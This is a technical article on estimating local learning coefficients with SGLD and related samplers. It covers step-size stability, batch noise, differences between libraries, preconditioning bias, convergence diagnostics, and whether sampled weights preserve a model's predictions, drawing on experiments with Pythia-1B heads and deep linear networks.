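With Wang and colleagues' settings for single heads (ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200), the chain diverges along any direction with h above 4,000 (a curvature above about 127), and the errors start at curvatures well below that.

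| Curvature μ | εh | Correct contribution to the estimate | Contribution with SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.065 | 0.069 |
| 6.7 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.47 | 2.34 |
| 120 | 3.8 | 0.47 | 9.47 |
| 130 | 4.1 | 0.48 | grows without limit |

In the earlier example with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, exact sampling at γ = 200 gave an LLC estimate of 0.53. SGLD with ε = 0.001 would give 2.41, which is above the maximum possible LLC of 1.5 for a model with three weights.

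A short run can also diverge without any visible error. A direction with curvature 127 is barely past the limit, so its jumps grow by only 0.5% per update. Over 200 updates, that direction would add about 420 to the estimate instead of just under 1/2, and every number would stay finite.

The limit also assumes that the curvature is the same everywhere, which isn't true of neural networks. In *From Global to Local*, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient therefore grows faster than linearly with distance when N is at least 2, and the usual convergence proofs for SGLD exclude such losses. For example, the loss x⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, so the formula does not predict instability there. With nβ = 72,000, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, however, a draw more than about 0.12 from the minimum overshoots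 to a point even further away, and the chain diverges. That distance is only about three times the typical spread. The chain will rarely reach it in any one direction, but a long chain in a space with thousands of such directions has many chances to.

### Steps that are too small

A chain starts at the trained weights, so after t small updates the variance along a direction is about (1 − e^(−εht))/h. While εht is much smaller than 1, this is just εt, whatever the curvature. If this holds for every direction throughout a run of T updates, and all draws enter the average, then

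estimate ≈ ¼ · nβ · ε · T · Σμ.

The estimate is then the total curvature multiplied by a constant that depends on the length of the run. Shrinking the step can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The sign of this regime is that doubling either ε or T doubles the estimate. Ji and colleagues' short runs on single heads were in this regime for every direction with a curvature well below about 140.

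The steepest direction limits the step size, and the number of updates then depends on the flattest direction one wants to count. For a 5% error in the variance of the steepest direction, the step size must be 0.19 divided by the largest h. The number of updates the flattest direction needs to reach 95% of its final variance is then about 16 times the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. In the three-direction example with nβ = 30, that is about 250 updates at γ = 200, 21,000 at γ = 2 and 150,000 at γ = 0.02. The estimate at γ = 0.02 is close to the true value, but it takes almost 600 times as many updates as the poor estimate at γ = 200.

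### Noise from small batches

Batch noise, which the update doesn't correct for, also widens the draws. If the gradient along a direction has variance s² between examples and the batch holds m independent examples, the variance of the draws rises by a further factor of

1 + ε · (nβ)² · s² / (4m).

For an average log loss, s² equals the curvature μ if the model's predictions match the data. The extra term is then (nβ/m)(εnβμ/4), where the second factor is roughly the step-size error along a steep direction. For a language model, m counts tokens rather than texts, although tokens from the same text aren't independent. Batch noise is therefore a minor problem with nβ = 30 and several thousand tokens per batch, but with nβ = 72,000 and 500 examples per batch it is about 144 times the step-size error.

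This matters to anyone who raises nβ so that the estimate reflects more than the trace. At a fixed step size, doubling nβ roughly doubles the step-size error along steep directions and quadruples the batch-noise term. Keeping both from growing requires cutting the step size by a factor of four, or halving it and doubling the batch size. The reference KL loss reduces the problem because its gradient at the trained weights is zero for every example, not just on average. The batch noise therefore starts at zero and grows only as the chain moves away from those weights.

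### The same number in different libraries

These limits hold for the half-step convention (gradient times ε/2). In the full-step convention (gradient times ε), the variance doubles at εh = 1 and the chain diverges when εh exceeds 2.

The research organization Timaeus maintains `devinterp`, an open-source library for LLC estimation. The SGLD class in its `devinterp.optim` package uses the half-step convention. The class's `temperature` argument is actually the inverse temperature nβ, so a larger value makes the distribution colder. By default, the step size ε is 0.01 and the localization strength γ is zero. If one sets nβ to 30 and γ to 200 but keeps the default step size, the sampler diverges along every direction with curvature above 6.7. The package also contains a second sampler, SGNHT, which multiplies the gradient by the full ε and has no pull towards the trained weights.

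Other libraries differ further. spider's *Sampler Options and Mathematical Updates*, which documents an unrelated package, describes an update that uses the full-step convention, with code that first divides the user's learning rate by the number of observations. In Normal Computing's SGLD function, the argument `beta` is the estimated variance of the gradient noise, not the inverse temperature.

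For ordinary SGLD, a short test shows which convention the code uses and whether its pull and noise match. With nβ set to zero, the variance of the displacement over all the sampled weights after one update should be ε in the half-step convention and 2ε in the full-step one. As the chain continues, the variance settles close to 1/γ if the pull and the noise match, provided the step is small. Code that combines a full-step pull with half-step noise gives half that value.

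### Five samplers on networks with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested how much the choice of sampler matters on deep linear networks, whose true LLC has a known formula. Besides plain SGLD, they tried two versions that adapt the step size for each weight. RMSProp-SGLD divides a weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, and AdamSGLD also averages the gradient over recent updates. The other two samplers, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum and friction to the chain.

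They used 100 randomly generated networks in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Every estimate came from a single chain of 50,000 updates with batches of 500 examples, and they discarded the first 90% of the chain. They set the inverse temperature to its theoretical default of about 72,000 and γ to 1.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the runs at those step sizes ended in NaN. An average over the remaining runs can therefore look accurate even when the sampler is close to failing. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. This advantage was clear with one million or more weights and less clear with 100,000.

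Above a certain step size, RMSProp-SGLD returned estimates orders of magnitude above d/2, with large spikes in the loss. AdamSGLD got worse gradually, and its loss curves showed no obvious sign that the step was too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD partly for this reason. The true learning coefficient of a transformer is unknown, so a sampler is easier to tune when its failures are obvious.

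A later revision of the paper complicates the recommendation. Hitchcock and Hoogland originally drew each network's solution at random. In the revision, they compared the samplers on large networks at the most degenerate solutions, where the LLC is lowest, and on small networks (two to five layers of at most 50 units) at less degenerate solutions, which they call generic. At the generic solutions, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the LLC. Plain SGLD did much better there than at the most degenerate solutions, where its estimates were too low and scattered. Larger steps didn't help plain SGLD much and caused more numerical failures. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across both kinds of solution.

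It isn't clear which result applies to an attention head. The small networks are much smaller than a Pythia-1B head, but no one has shown that a trained head sits at a maximally degenerate solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland couldn't repeat the comparison at larger sizes because the true value at a generic solution becomes infeasible to calculate. They also chose each sampler's step size in this comparison by its accuracy against the true values, which is impossible for a head.

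### One attention head at four step sizes

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared plain SGLD with RMSProp-SGLD on a language model. They trained a four-layer transformer without MLPs, with eight heads per layer, and estimated component-level LLCs at several checkpoints with step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. They show results for one head, the second in the third layer.

The RMSProp-SGLD curves were more consistent across step sizes, and the loss spiked far less often during sampling. When the step was too large, the sampler returned NaN. They warn that plain SGLD might instead return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of trouble. The calculation for a curvature of 127 shows how this can happen.

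This is evidence about stability rather than accuracy, because four curves that agree could all be wrong by the same amount. The step sizes also aren't directly comparable between the two samplers. If a weight's gradient is typically 0.01, RMSProp-SGLD with ε = 0.001 updates that weight roughly as plain SGLD would with ε = 0.1. The comparison therefore shows that RMSProp-SGLD tolerates a wider range of settings, but not that it is better than plain SGLD at the same effective step size.

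For the same reason, settings don't carry over from one sampler to the other. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used RMSProp-SGLD on a small deep linear network with ε = 0.001 and γ = 5,000. With these values, plain SGLD in the half-step convention would diverge in every direction, including the flat ones, because εγ alone is 5.

### What preconditioning does to the distribution

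Rescaling each weight's step is called *preconditioning*. If the scales are constant, preconditioning doesn't change the distribution the chain samples in the limit of small steps, because it rescales the gradient, the pull and the noise consistently. It only makes weights with small gradients move faster.

In RMSProp-SGLD, the scales depend on recent gradients, which depend on where the chain has been. A chain that takes smaller steps where gradients are large spends more time in those places, which usually have a higher loss. Exact sampling requires a correction term for the way the scale changes with the weights. The update in spider's documentation includes such a term, but Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode for RMSProp-SGLD doesn't.

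A single quadratic direction shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the scale follows the current gradient exactly, so that the step is proportional to 1/|x|. Without the correction, the sampled density is the intended Gaussian multiplied by |x|. The average of x² is then 2/h instead of 1/h, which doubles the direction's contribution to the estimate. The actual bias should be smaller, because real implementations average squared gradients over many updates and batch noise makes that average less sensitive to position. The bias is upward, like the overestimates at generic solutions that Hitchcock and Hoogland say they cannot explain. They report no run with the correction term, which would test whether its omission explains the overestimates.

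The problem is easy to avoid by letting the scales adapt during burn-in and then fixing them for the draws used in the estimate. The `freeze_preconditioner_sampling` setting in spider does this. If the scales still vary during those draws, anyone reporting the estimate should say so.

Preconditioning also moves the risk of divergence from steep directions to flat ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland calculate the scales from the loss gradient alone and leave out the pull toward the trained value. A weight with almost no gradient therefore gets a very large step, and the pull can make it overshoot the trained value. With ε = 0.001 and a typical gradient of 0.001, the effective step is about 1. If γ is 200, the effective step times γ is then about 200, fifty times the limit. A small constant in the denominator caps the step, and a published estimate should report it along with ε.

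### Sweeping the step size and the inverse temperature

In practice, people choose the settings by running the estimator on a grid. Timaeus' *devinterp package* has included a tool for this, `EpsilonBetaAnalyzer`, which runs the estimator at every combination of ε and β and plots the results. By default it tries eight values of each, with ε between 0.000001 and 0.01, and averages the last 50 steps of each run. It can also plot results from several models together.

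At fixed nβ, a working sampler should return the same estimate at every adequate step size ε, so any change with ε is an error. The estimate may legitimately rise with nβ, so one should look for a flat stretch in ε separately at each nβ. This stretch moves to smaller steps as nβ increases, because the steepest directions become narrower.

A sweep for one component could go as follows:

1. Fix γ and the units of displacement, and estimate the component's largest curvature. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix of second derivatives usually finds it within a few dozen multiplications. For plain SGLD, 0.19/(nβμ + γ) is then a sensible upper end for the step size.
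2. Choose three or four values of nβ over a factor of at least 100. For each one, try step sizes from well below that upper end to somewhat above it, about a factor of three apart.
3. Make the runs longer as the steps get smaller, so that ε times the number of updates stays constant. With a fixed run length, small steps give low estimates just because the chain hasn't had time to spread. For example, 200 updates at ε = 0.000001 and γ = 200 bring a flat direction to only 4% of its final variance.
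4. Find the range of step sizes over which the estimate doesn't change beyond the scatter between chains, and choose a value inside that range. The largest step that merely avoids NaN is too large.

Each type of component needs its own sweep, at an early and a late checkpoint at least, because curvature differs between heads and MLPs and changes during training. If the steepest direction is steeper early in training, a step size that works at a late checkpoint can make the sampler diverge at an early one. The step size can differ between checkpoints and the estimates will still be comparable, provided each step size lies in the flat range for its checkpoint, but nβ and γ have to stay the same.

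Such a sweep takes a lot of compute for small models and much more for large ones. One curve for one head in the four-layer transformer took Hitchcock and Hoogland about 15 minutes on a TPU (a Google chip for machine learning), so a grid of 64 settings over the same checkpoints would take about 16 hours per head. Sweeping a few representative heads and MLPs at two or three checkpoints is a reasonable compromise.

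The `MalaAcceptanceRate` callback in Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package* also checks the step size, without needing a grid. It computes how often an exact version of the sampler, which can reject a bad step, would have accepted SGLD's steps. A rate near 1 suggests the steps are small enough. A lower rate is harder to interpret, because the rate falls as the number of weights grows even if the error along each direction stays the same. The rate also includes batch noise if the losses before and after a step come from different batches.

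None of this is automatic. *DevInterp* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) lists as a known issue that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science". The examples in Timaeus' version 2.0 of *DevInterp* use ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and four chains of 200 draws, the same values as Wang and colleagues. Timaeus adds that all sampling is sensitive to such settings and refers users to its Sampling Hyperparameter Guide. The new version lets users restrict sampling to a single head, MLP or layer by name, which makes it easier to repeat a sweep for different components.

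### Why a flat range can mislead

An estimate that changes with the step size is wrong for at least some of the step sizes. Even if the estimate stays constant over a range of step sizes, it can be wrong throughout that range.

One cause is a large gap between curvatures. Suppose a component has two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and the settings are nβ = 30 and γ = 0.02. Exact sampling would give an estimate of 0.97. In a run of 200 updates, the steep direction settles quickly and the flat one hardly moves. Averaging the second half of the run gives 0.50 at ε = 0.000015 and 0.52 at ε = 0.00006. Quadrupling the step size barely changes the estimate, even though both values are nearly 50% too low. Making the run ten times longer wouldn't reveal much of the error either, because the flat direction needs more than 100,000 updates to settle at these step sizes. Errors can also cancel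 when steep directions spread too far and flat ones don't spread far enough.

The missing correction in RMSProp-SGLD is harder to detect, because smaller steps don't remove the bias. Repeating a few settings with plain SGLD, or with the scales fixed after burn-in, can reveal it if the estimates in the flat ranges differ. Even if they agree, the shared value depends on the chosen nβ and γ and can still be far from the LLC.

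## Checking that the chains have converged

The chain settles much more slowly in directions with little curvature than in steep ones, which is why an estimate can look stable over a range of step sizes and still be wrong. For a quadratic loss, the settling time depends only on the curvature and the sampler's settings, so one can calculate before a run whether the chain is long enough for its draws to follow the intended distribution.

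### How long the pull needs to act

Along a direction in which the loss is constant, each update multiplies the chain's displacement from the trained weights by 1 − εγ/2 and adds fresh noise. After t updates, about e^(−εγt/2) of any earlier displacement remains, so it takes about 2/(εγ) updates for that displacement to fall to 37%. By then, the variance of a chain that started at the trained weights is 86% of its final value of 1/γ. After far fewer updates, the chain is still a random walk, and each weight spreads by √(εt) whatever the value of γ.

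Many published chains are rather short compared with the number of updates the pull needs. Those of Ji and colleagues on Pythia-1B heads stop after 160 updates, but the pull would need 6.7 million. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight chains of 4,000 updates with ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01, for which the pull needs 4 million. The chains of Wang and colleagues, however, run about twenty times as long as the pull needs. The table also includes the baseline settings of Cullen and colleagues for modular addition.

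| Model | Updates the pull needs | Updates per chain | Spread per weight at the end | Intended spread, 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer, single heads | 10 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Modular-addition network | 4,000 | 700 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| In-context regression transformers | 4,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Pythia-1B, single heads | 6,700,000 | 160 | 0.06 | 9.1 |

In the last two rows, γ has almost no effect on the run. Someone who repeated the Pythia-1B run with γ a hundred times larger would get nearly the same estimate and might wrongly conclude that the estimate is robust to the choice of γ.

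Timaeus' `devinterp` library defaults to 10 chains of 100 draws with no burn-in. Since the default γ is zero, the chains never converge along flat directions, and the default step size of 0.01 spreads each weight by √(0.01 × 100) = 1 over the run. The documentation lists a warning for runs with fewer burn-in updates than draws, which includes the default run.

Curvature μ in the loss adds to the pull, so the settling time becomes 2/(ε(nβμ + γ)), and directions with higher curvature settle sooner. With Wang and colleagues' settings, every direction with positive curvature settles in 10 updates or fewer, so the lack of burn-in lowers the estimate by only 2–3%. In the regression transformers, where nβ was 30 and the burn-in was 2,500 updates, directions with a curvature above about 0.5 had time to settle before the first draw.

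### The Pythia-1B sweep

Ji and colleagues made 49,588 estimates, covering 161 sets of weights (144 heads and MLPs, 16 complete layers and the full model) at 154 checkpoints on two versions of the task, one with two bracket types and one with four. Each version had 128 bracket strings of 128 tokens, in batches of eight. Every estimate came from two chains, each with 60 draws after burn-in, at nβ = 1.77. They calibrated the settings on heads at step 2,000 and scaled them by hand for larger sets of weights.

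| Sampled weights | ε | γ | Burn-in | Updates the pull needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.000025 | 0.012 | 100 | 6.7 million |
| One MLP | 0.000015 | 0.025 | 100 | 5.3 million |
| One layer | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 120 | 4 million |
| Full model | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 150 | 4 million |

The values they report average over all updates, including burn-in. To find out how much this matters, they recomputed the estimates from only the final 60 draws wherever they had stored the loss at every update. This covered 20,654 cases for single components on the task with four bracket types, but none from the final checkpoint.

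In 90.5% of these cases, the mean loss was higher in the second half of the 60 draws than in the first. The median increase was 0.128 nats, or about 0.23 in the estimate. These chains were still moving away from the trained weights when they stopped, so Ji and colleagues describe the results as responses to a finite-length run rather than as converged estimates.

Using only the final draws raised the estimates by a median of 0.539. Among cases with an original estimate above 0.1, the median ratio of the new estimate to the original was 1.89. A random walk on a quadratic loss would give a ratio of 1.63, because the excess loss grows in proportion to the number of updates. Directions that had begun to settle would lower that ratio. The higher observed ratio therefore suggests that the loss rose faster than a quadratic over the distance the chains travelled, which was typically several times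 the size of the weights.

The choice of draws hardly affected the order of the components. At the 140 checkpoints with complete data, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.994. This shows that including the burn-in doesn't distort the ranking, but it is weak evidence that converged chains would rank the components the same way, because both averages come from the same 160 updates. If every chain is a random walk on a quadratic loss, switching from one average to the other multiplies every component's estimate by 1.63, so the ranking can't change.

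### Loss traces

The usual first check is to plot the loss against the number of updates. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* reports choosing the burn-in and the minimum chain length by eye from such plots. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends also plotting the running estimate, which is the value one would get by stopping the chain at each point. This second plot can reveal chains that diverge, escape to another region, or haven't levelled off. In one of the paper's examples, the step size is so small that the estimate is still changing at the end of each chain. Timaeus' library can compute the running estimate during sampling, with its mean and standard deviation across chains at each draw.

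A running average reacts slowly. After 1,000 draws, the next 100 contribute only 9% of the average, so a late jump in the loss barely shows. The plot should also include the raw losses, where such a jump is easier to see.

Escapes are easy to see in traces. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows an example in a small network, where a chain suddenly drops to a different solution with a lower loss. The paper's remedy was to run ten chains per solution, discard any chain with more than 5% of its draws below the starting loss, and adjust the step size by hand until most chains passed this test. This removes most escapes. But a chain that starts at a minimum and hardly moves also passes, so passing isn't evidence of convergence.

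A loss trace can also look level when the estimate has a large error. Suppose a component has 1,000 directions, each with a curvature of 0.001, and the chain uses the same settings as for the regression transformers. These directions would add 375 to the estimate if the chain had converged, but their contribution only rises from 1.9 to 3.0 between updates 2,500 and 4,000. If steeper directions contribute 50 and the losses fluctuate by a few percent, the fluctuations will hide the rise.

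Cullen and colleagues warn about a more extreme case, in which the step size is so small that the chain barely moves and the estimate stays near zero. The trace of such a chain looks stationary because any drift is small compared with the batch noise.

### Comparing the two halves of a chain

Comparing the mean loss in the first and second halves of the kept draws measures any drift, but the drift is harder to see when more of the chain has been discarded. For a random walk on a quadratic loss with no burn-in, the mean excess loss in the second half is three times that in the first. With 100 updates of burn-in and 60 draws, as in the Pythia-1B sweep, it is 26% higher. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of each chain in their tests on deep linear networks, which would reduce the difference to only 5% even though the chain is no closer to convergence. A long burn-in therefore makes this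 check less sensitive unless enough draws are kept after it.

Running the chain four times as long, with the same proportion of burn-in, is a more sensitive test, because the estimate grows in proportion to the number of updates if the chain is still moving like a random walk. This test can still miss slow directions when steep ones dominate the estimate, so one should also compare the run length with 2/(εγ) updates. No direction takes longer than that to settle if the loss is quadratic with a minimum at the trained weights.

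### Why agreement between chains proves little

The standard deviation across chains, which researchers often report as the uncertainty of an estimate, measures only the random error. Chains that start at the same weights with the same settings drift at the same average rate, so they can agree closely throughout the run without having converged.

Chains agree more closely as the number of directions grows. With 10,000 directions of equal curvature, the excess loss of a random walk differs from its expected value by about √(2/10,000), or 1.4%. Two chains will therefore usually agree to within a few percent after 100 updates, even if the excess loss would eventually become a thousand times larger. Running more chains would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. In the Pythia-1B sweep, both chains also used the same batches in the same order, so they differed only in the added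 Gaussian noise.

Comparing chains is more informative when they start from different points. In a separate experiment at the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues started each chain from an independent draw from the localizing Gaussian instead of from the trained weights. These draws are too spread out along steep directions, whereas chains started at the trained weights begin with no spread. For a quadratic loss, the expected excess loss falls towards its converged value in chains started from the Gaussian and rises towards it in chains started at the trained weights. If the two kinds of chain reach the same excess loss, the converged value should be close to it.

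Starting the chains from the Gaussian also gives completely flat directions the correct spread from the first step. This is practical only if the pull toward the trained weights is strong enough to keep the starting points close to them. At the sweep's γ of 0.012, starting this way would add noise with a standard deviation of 9 to each weight, erasing the trained component.

### R-hat and effective sample size

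R-hat compares the differences between chains with the variation inside them. If W is the average variance within a chain and V is the variance of the chain means, then for long chains

R-hat ≈ √(1 + V/W).

When the chains agree, V is much smaller than W and R-hat is close to 1. This simple form of R-hat would not detect the drift in the Pythia-1B sweep, because chains that rise together have nearly equal means. The usual remedy is to split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains. Four chains that rise steadily, with no other variation, then have an R-hat of about 2.1. Ji and colleagues take the larger of two split versions. One replaces the values with ranks so that a few extreme draws can't dominate, and the other detects chains with the same centre but a different spread.

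Random variation can still hide a drift. With four chains, split R-hat stays below the strict limit of 1.01 if the loss rises over the kept draws by less than about half the standard deviation of the individual losses. Batch losses vary more than losses on the full data set, so computing R-hat from them makes a drifting chain more likely to pass. It is better to compute R-hat from losses on a fixed, larger set of examples, evaluated at some of the draws.

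Effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same random error as the correlated draws in the chain. If the correlation between neighbouring losses is ρ and decays geometrically, N draws are equivalent to about N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With Wang and colleagues' settings, ρ is about 0.81 along nearly flat directions, so 200 draws are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the four chains together to about 84. This may be enough for a precise average, because the total loss varies little when many directions contribute, but it is well below the 400 usually required for judging convergence. The Pythia-1B sweep couldn't meet that requirement even with independent draws, because it kept only 120 per estimate.

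Cullen and colleagues rightly say that effective sample size matters more than the raw number of draws, and they prefer reporting it to thinning the chain heavily. They give typical ranges of 4 to 8 chains, 100 to 500 updates of burn-in and 200 to 1,000 draws. If one keeps every draw, the longest of these chains has only 1,500 updates, but the pull needs 4,000 at their baseline settings.

The estimate of effective sample size can also be too high, because it is based on correlations within the run and misses those that last much longer than the run. Batch noise again inflates the estimate by making neighbouring losses less similar.

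It also helps to track the squared distance from the trained weights, because it includes movement in directions that barely affect the loss. If most directions are nearly flat, this distance levels off at about 1/γ per weight in a converged chain, whereas in a random walk it grows by ε per weight with each update. Timaeus' library includes a callback for the norm of the weights, but the distance from the starting point is easier to compare with these values.

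Sweeping the settings does not replace these checks. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) presents its own sweeps as a way to find a stable operating point, not as proof that the sampler has converged in a neural network. Its toy experiments ran 100,000 updates, with the first 30% as burn-in, to sample the two-weight loss u²v².

### Chains that had to pass a strict screen

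Ji and colleagues also ran samplers with a Metropolis correction, which are much more reliable than SGLD, and held them to a strict standard. After proposing a step, these samplers compute the loss on the full data set and accept or reject the step with a probability that makes the long-run distribution exactly right. The correction removes the step-size error and the batch noise, but it doesn't guarantee that a chain moves quickly. The loss was the reference KL loss, and the localizing Gaussian had standard deviation r, measured relative to the typical weight in each tensor. In these units, γ = 1/r².

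At the final checkpoint, they sampled all 144 heads and MLPs on both synthetic and natural bracket text, with nβ = 1,000 and r = 0.1. Each case had four chains, with 256 updates of burn-in and 512 draws. All 288 cases passed a screen that required an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 400. This test was fairly easy because nβ/γ was only 10, so the loss hardly changed the distribution from the plain Gaussian. The sampler could therefore take very large steps, each keeping only 44% of the old displacement and replacing the rest with fresh noise.

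Some variations on these settings took longer. In a further 288 cases covering 18 components, 246 passed with 512 draws per chain, 37 needed 1,024 and three needed 2,048. The last two, both for the MLP in the final layer with a wider Gaussian, needed 4,096 draws and a different step size. Extending only the runs that fail gives a doubtful run several chances to pass. Ji and colleagues limited this risk by using only the diagnostics to decide when to extend a run and by keeping the original random numbers.

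A harder test covered 630 combinations of seven components (four heads and three MLPs), six checkpoints, three values of r (0.05, 0.15 and 0.4) and five values of nβ from 100 to 1,000,000. For each combination, Ji and colleagues sampled both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation, so a combination passes only if both sets of chains converge. They used full-data gradients and four chains, each with 1,024 updates of adaptive warm-up followed by 1,024 draws at fixed settings.

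For the loss, 405 of the 630 pairs passed the convergence check, which required R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. Only 329 pairs passed for every quantity that Ji and colleagues recorded. Failures were concentrated at nβ of 100,000 or more and, for the MLPs, at r = 0.4. At these high values of nβ, the steepest directions force small steps, so draws stay correlated for longer in the other directions. At r = 0.4, the draws also changed the MLPs' predictions by more than the tolerances Ji and colleagues had set.

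The failures at high nβ matter most for anyone who wants a count of constrained directions. At r = 0.15 and nβ = 100,000, nβ/γ is 2,250, where the Pythia-1B estimates have only begun to behave like a count. The chains that passed reliably had nβ of at most 10,000 and r of at most 0.15. In that range, Ji and colleagues found that the estimate grew in proportion to nβ, as a rescaled trace does. At higher nβ, they consider the approach to a count "indicated rather than resolved" by the samples. These chains used exact gradients, a Metropolis correction and more than 2,000 updates each, so a few hundred updates of ordinary SGLD are unlikely to do better on the same components.

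## Checking that the draws stay near the trained weights

A converged chain follows the distribution that nβ and γ define, but most of that distribution can lie far from the trained weights. The estimate then reflects weights at which the network makes quite different predictions. Running the chain longer makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this.

### A small spread per weight is a large distance

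The pull acts on each weight separately, but the network is affected by all the changes together. A Pythia-1B head has 2,097,920 weights, and γ = 100 allows each a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical distance between a draw and the trained weights is then 0.1 × √2,097,920, or about 145.

Almost every draw lies very close to that distance. For a Gaussian in many dimensions, the distance from the centre has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 times the spread per weight, or 0.07 here. A draw at a distance below 140 is practically impossible, even though the density is highest at the trained weights. The draws form a thin shell and never come near the centre, because the chain is moving in two million dimensions rather than two. The loss restricts the draws along steep directions, but there are too few of those to change the total distance much.

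A distance of 145 is large compared with the weights themselves. The displacements that Ji and colleagues measured in their tests imply a typical weight of about 0.013. A head with weights of that size is a vector of length 19, so a draw at a distance of 145 is mostly noise.

### The region of preserved predictions

Ji and colleagues define how far is too far by what happens to the model's outputs. A displacement lies inside their region of preserved predictions if it meets four conditions:

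- The average KL divergence from the trained model's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The cross-entropy loss changes by at most 0.1 nats in either direction.
- Accuracy changes by at most 0.02, or two percentage points.
- No tensor moves by more than half its root-mean-square (RMS) size.

The first three conditions must hold both at the positions before a closing bracket and over all positions in the strings. They must also hold at half and at a quarter of the displacement, which excludes settings where the predictions recover only at the full displacement.

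These tolerances are conventions, and someone else could reasonably choose 0.01 or 0.05 nats. Ji and colleagues fixed theirs before comparing their measurements across training, so they didn't tune them to the results. The limit on tensors differs in kind from the other three, because a large change of basis between a head's value and output slices violates it without changing any predictions. If a chain leaves the region, it is therefore worth reporting which condition failed.

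The KL condition detects changes that can look harmless in the loss trace. For example, a chain that lowers the loss on bracket strings has changed the model's predictions.

The total curvatures given earlier show roughly where the draws reach the KL limit of 0.02 nats. For a typical head at the final checkpoint, the average KL divergence reaches that limit when each weight spreads by r = 0.63 times its tensor's RMS, so the limit on spread, half the RMS, applies first. For the steepest MLPs, the KL limit applies first, at r = 0.2.

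Draws that leave the region even slightly can distort an estimate. In the Metropolis-corrected chains that Ji and colleagues ran at r = 0.4, the draws for MLPs left the region, with KL divergences of up to 0.05 nats. At nβ = 1,000, the estimate for the MLP in layer 2 was 2% above its quadratic approximation at initialization, 44% above at step 2,000 and 27% above at step 32,000. A curve of such estimates over training would therefore mix changes in curvature with changes in how the loss behaves farther from the trained weights. For heads, the excess was at most 11%, and at r = 0.05 every estimate was within 1.2% of the approximation.

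Readers can sometimes detect a problem in a published estimate without rerunning anything, because dividing the estimate by nβ gives the average rise in the loss. If every draw is inside the region, this rise is at most 0.02 nats for the reference KL loss and 0.1 nats for cross-entropy, so at nβ = 30 the estimate is at most 0.6 for the KL loss and 3 for cross-entropy. A cross-entropy estimate of 20 at the same nβ means the loss rose by 0.67 nats on average, so many of the draws must have been outside the region. A low estimate doesn't show that the draws were inside, because rises and falls in the loss can cancel.

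### The displacement test

Ji and colleagues tested whether ordinary SGLD chains stay in this region. They sampled four attention heads, one MLP and the full model at training steps 0, 2,000, 32,000 and 143,000, running two chains for each of the 24 conditions.

They used γ = 100 and nβ = 636 for what they call the standard settings of the reference library. This nβ is n/log n for their 5,475 scored positions. They also tried nβ = 1,700, and two step sizes at each nβ. Every chain made 160 updates with batches of eight strings. The table also includes the settings of their large sweep and a run with a very strong pull. Displacements and KL divergences are medians at the end of the chain.

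| Settings | Displacement relative to weight size | KL from trained model (nats) | Chains ending inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.00001 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 0.00001 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0 of 48 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.53 | 0 of 48 |
| Large sweep (nβ = 1.77) | 4.76 | 3.28 | 0 of 48 |
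| γ = 1,000,000, ε = 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

These failures were large. The smallest median displacement at γ = 100 is about six times the limit for a tensor, and the smallest median KL divergence is 78 times the limit for predictions. At the larger step size, the chains for the MLP and the full model diverged.

Raising nβ from 636 to 1,700 left the displacement unchanged, because the displacement comes almost entirely from the added noise. Over 160 updates at ε = 0.00001, the noise spreads each weight by about 0.04 regardless of the loss. In a typical update, the loss gradient's contribution was at most about 0.4% of the noise's. But the gradient pushes in a consistent direction, so its effect accumulates, and the KL divergence did rise with nβ. The chains were partly retraining the model on the bracket strings, which made most of the estimates negative.

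It is debatable whether these settings are standard. Timaeus' own examples give no value for γ and use a larger step size, 0.001. Over their 200 draws, the noise alone would spread each weight by 0.1 at γ = 100 and by 0.45 with no pull toward the trained weights. The chains in the test used a smaller step size and moved less than either distance, so the test was probably not unusually harsh for a model with weights of this size.

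### A run without the loss gradient

Ji and colleagues also ran a control using the settings of their large sweep rather than the standard ones. They removed the loss gradient from the update and kept everything else the same, including the sequence of random noise.

For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss at the trained weights was 1.38 nats. The loss averaged 10.56 during ordinary SGLD and 11.59 without the gradient. A model that gave each of Pythia's 50,304 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.83. In both chains, the model had therefore lost its ability to predict brackets, and the gradient reduced the increase in loss by only about a tenth.

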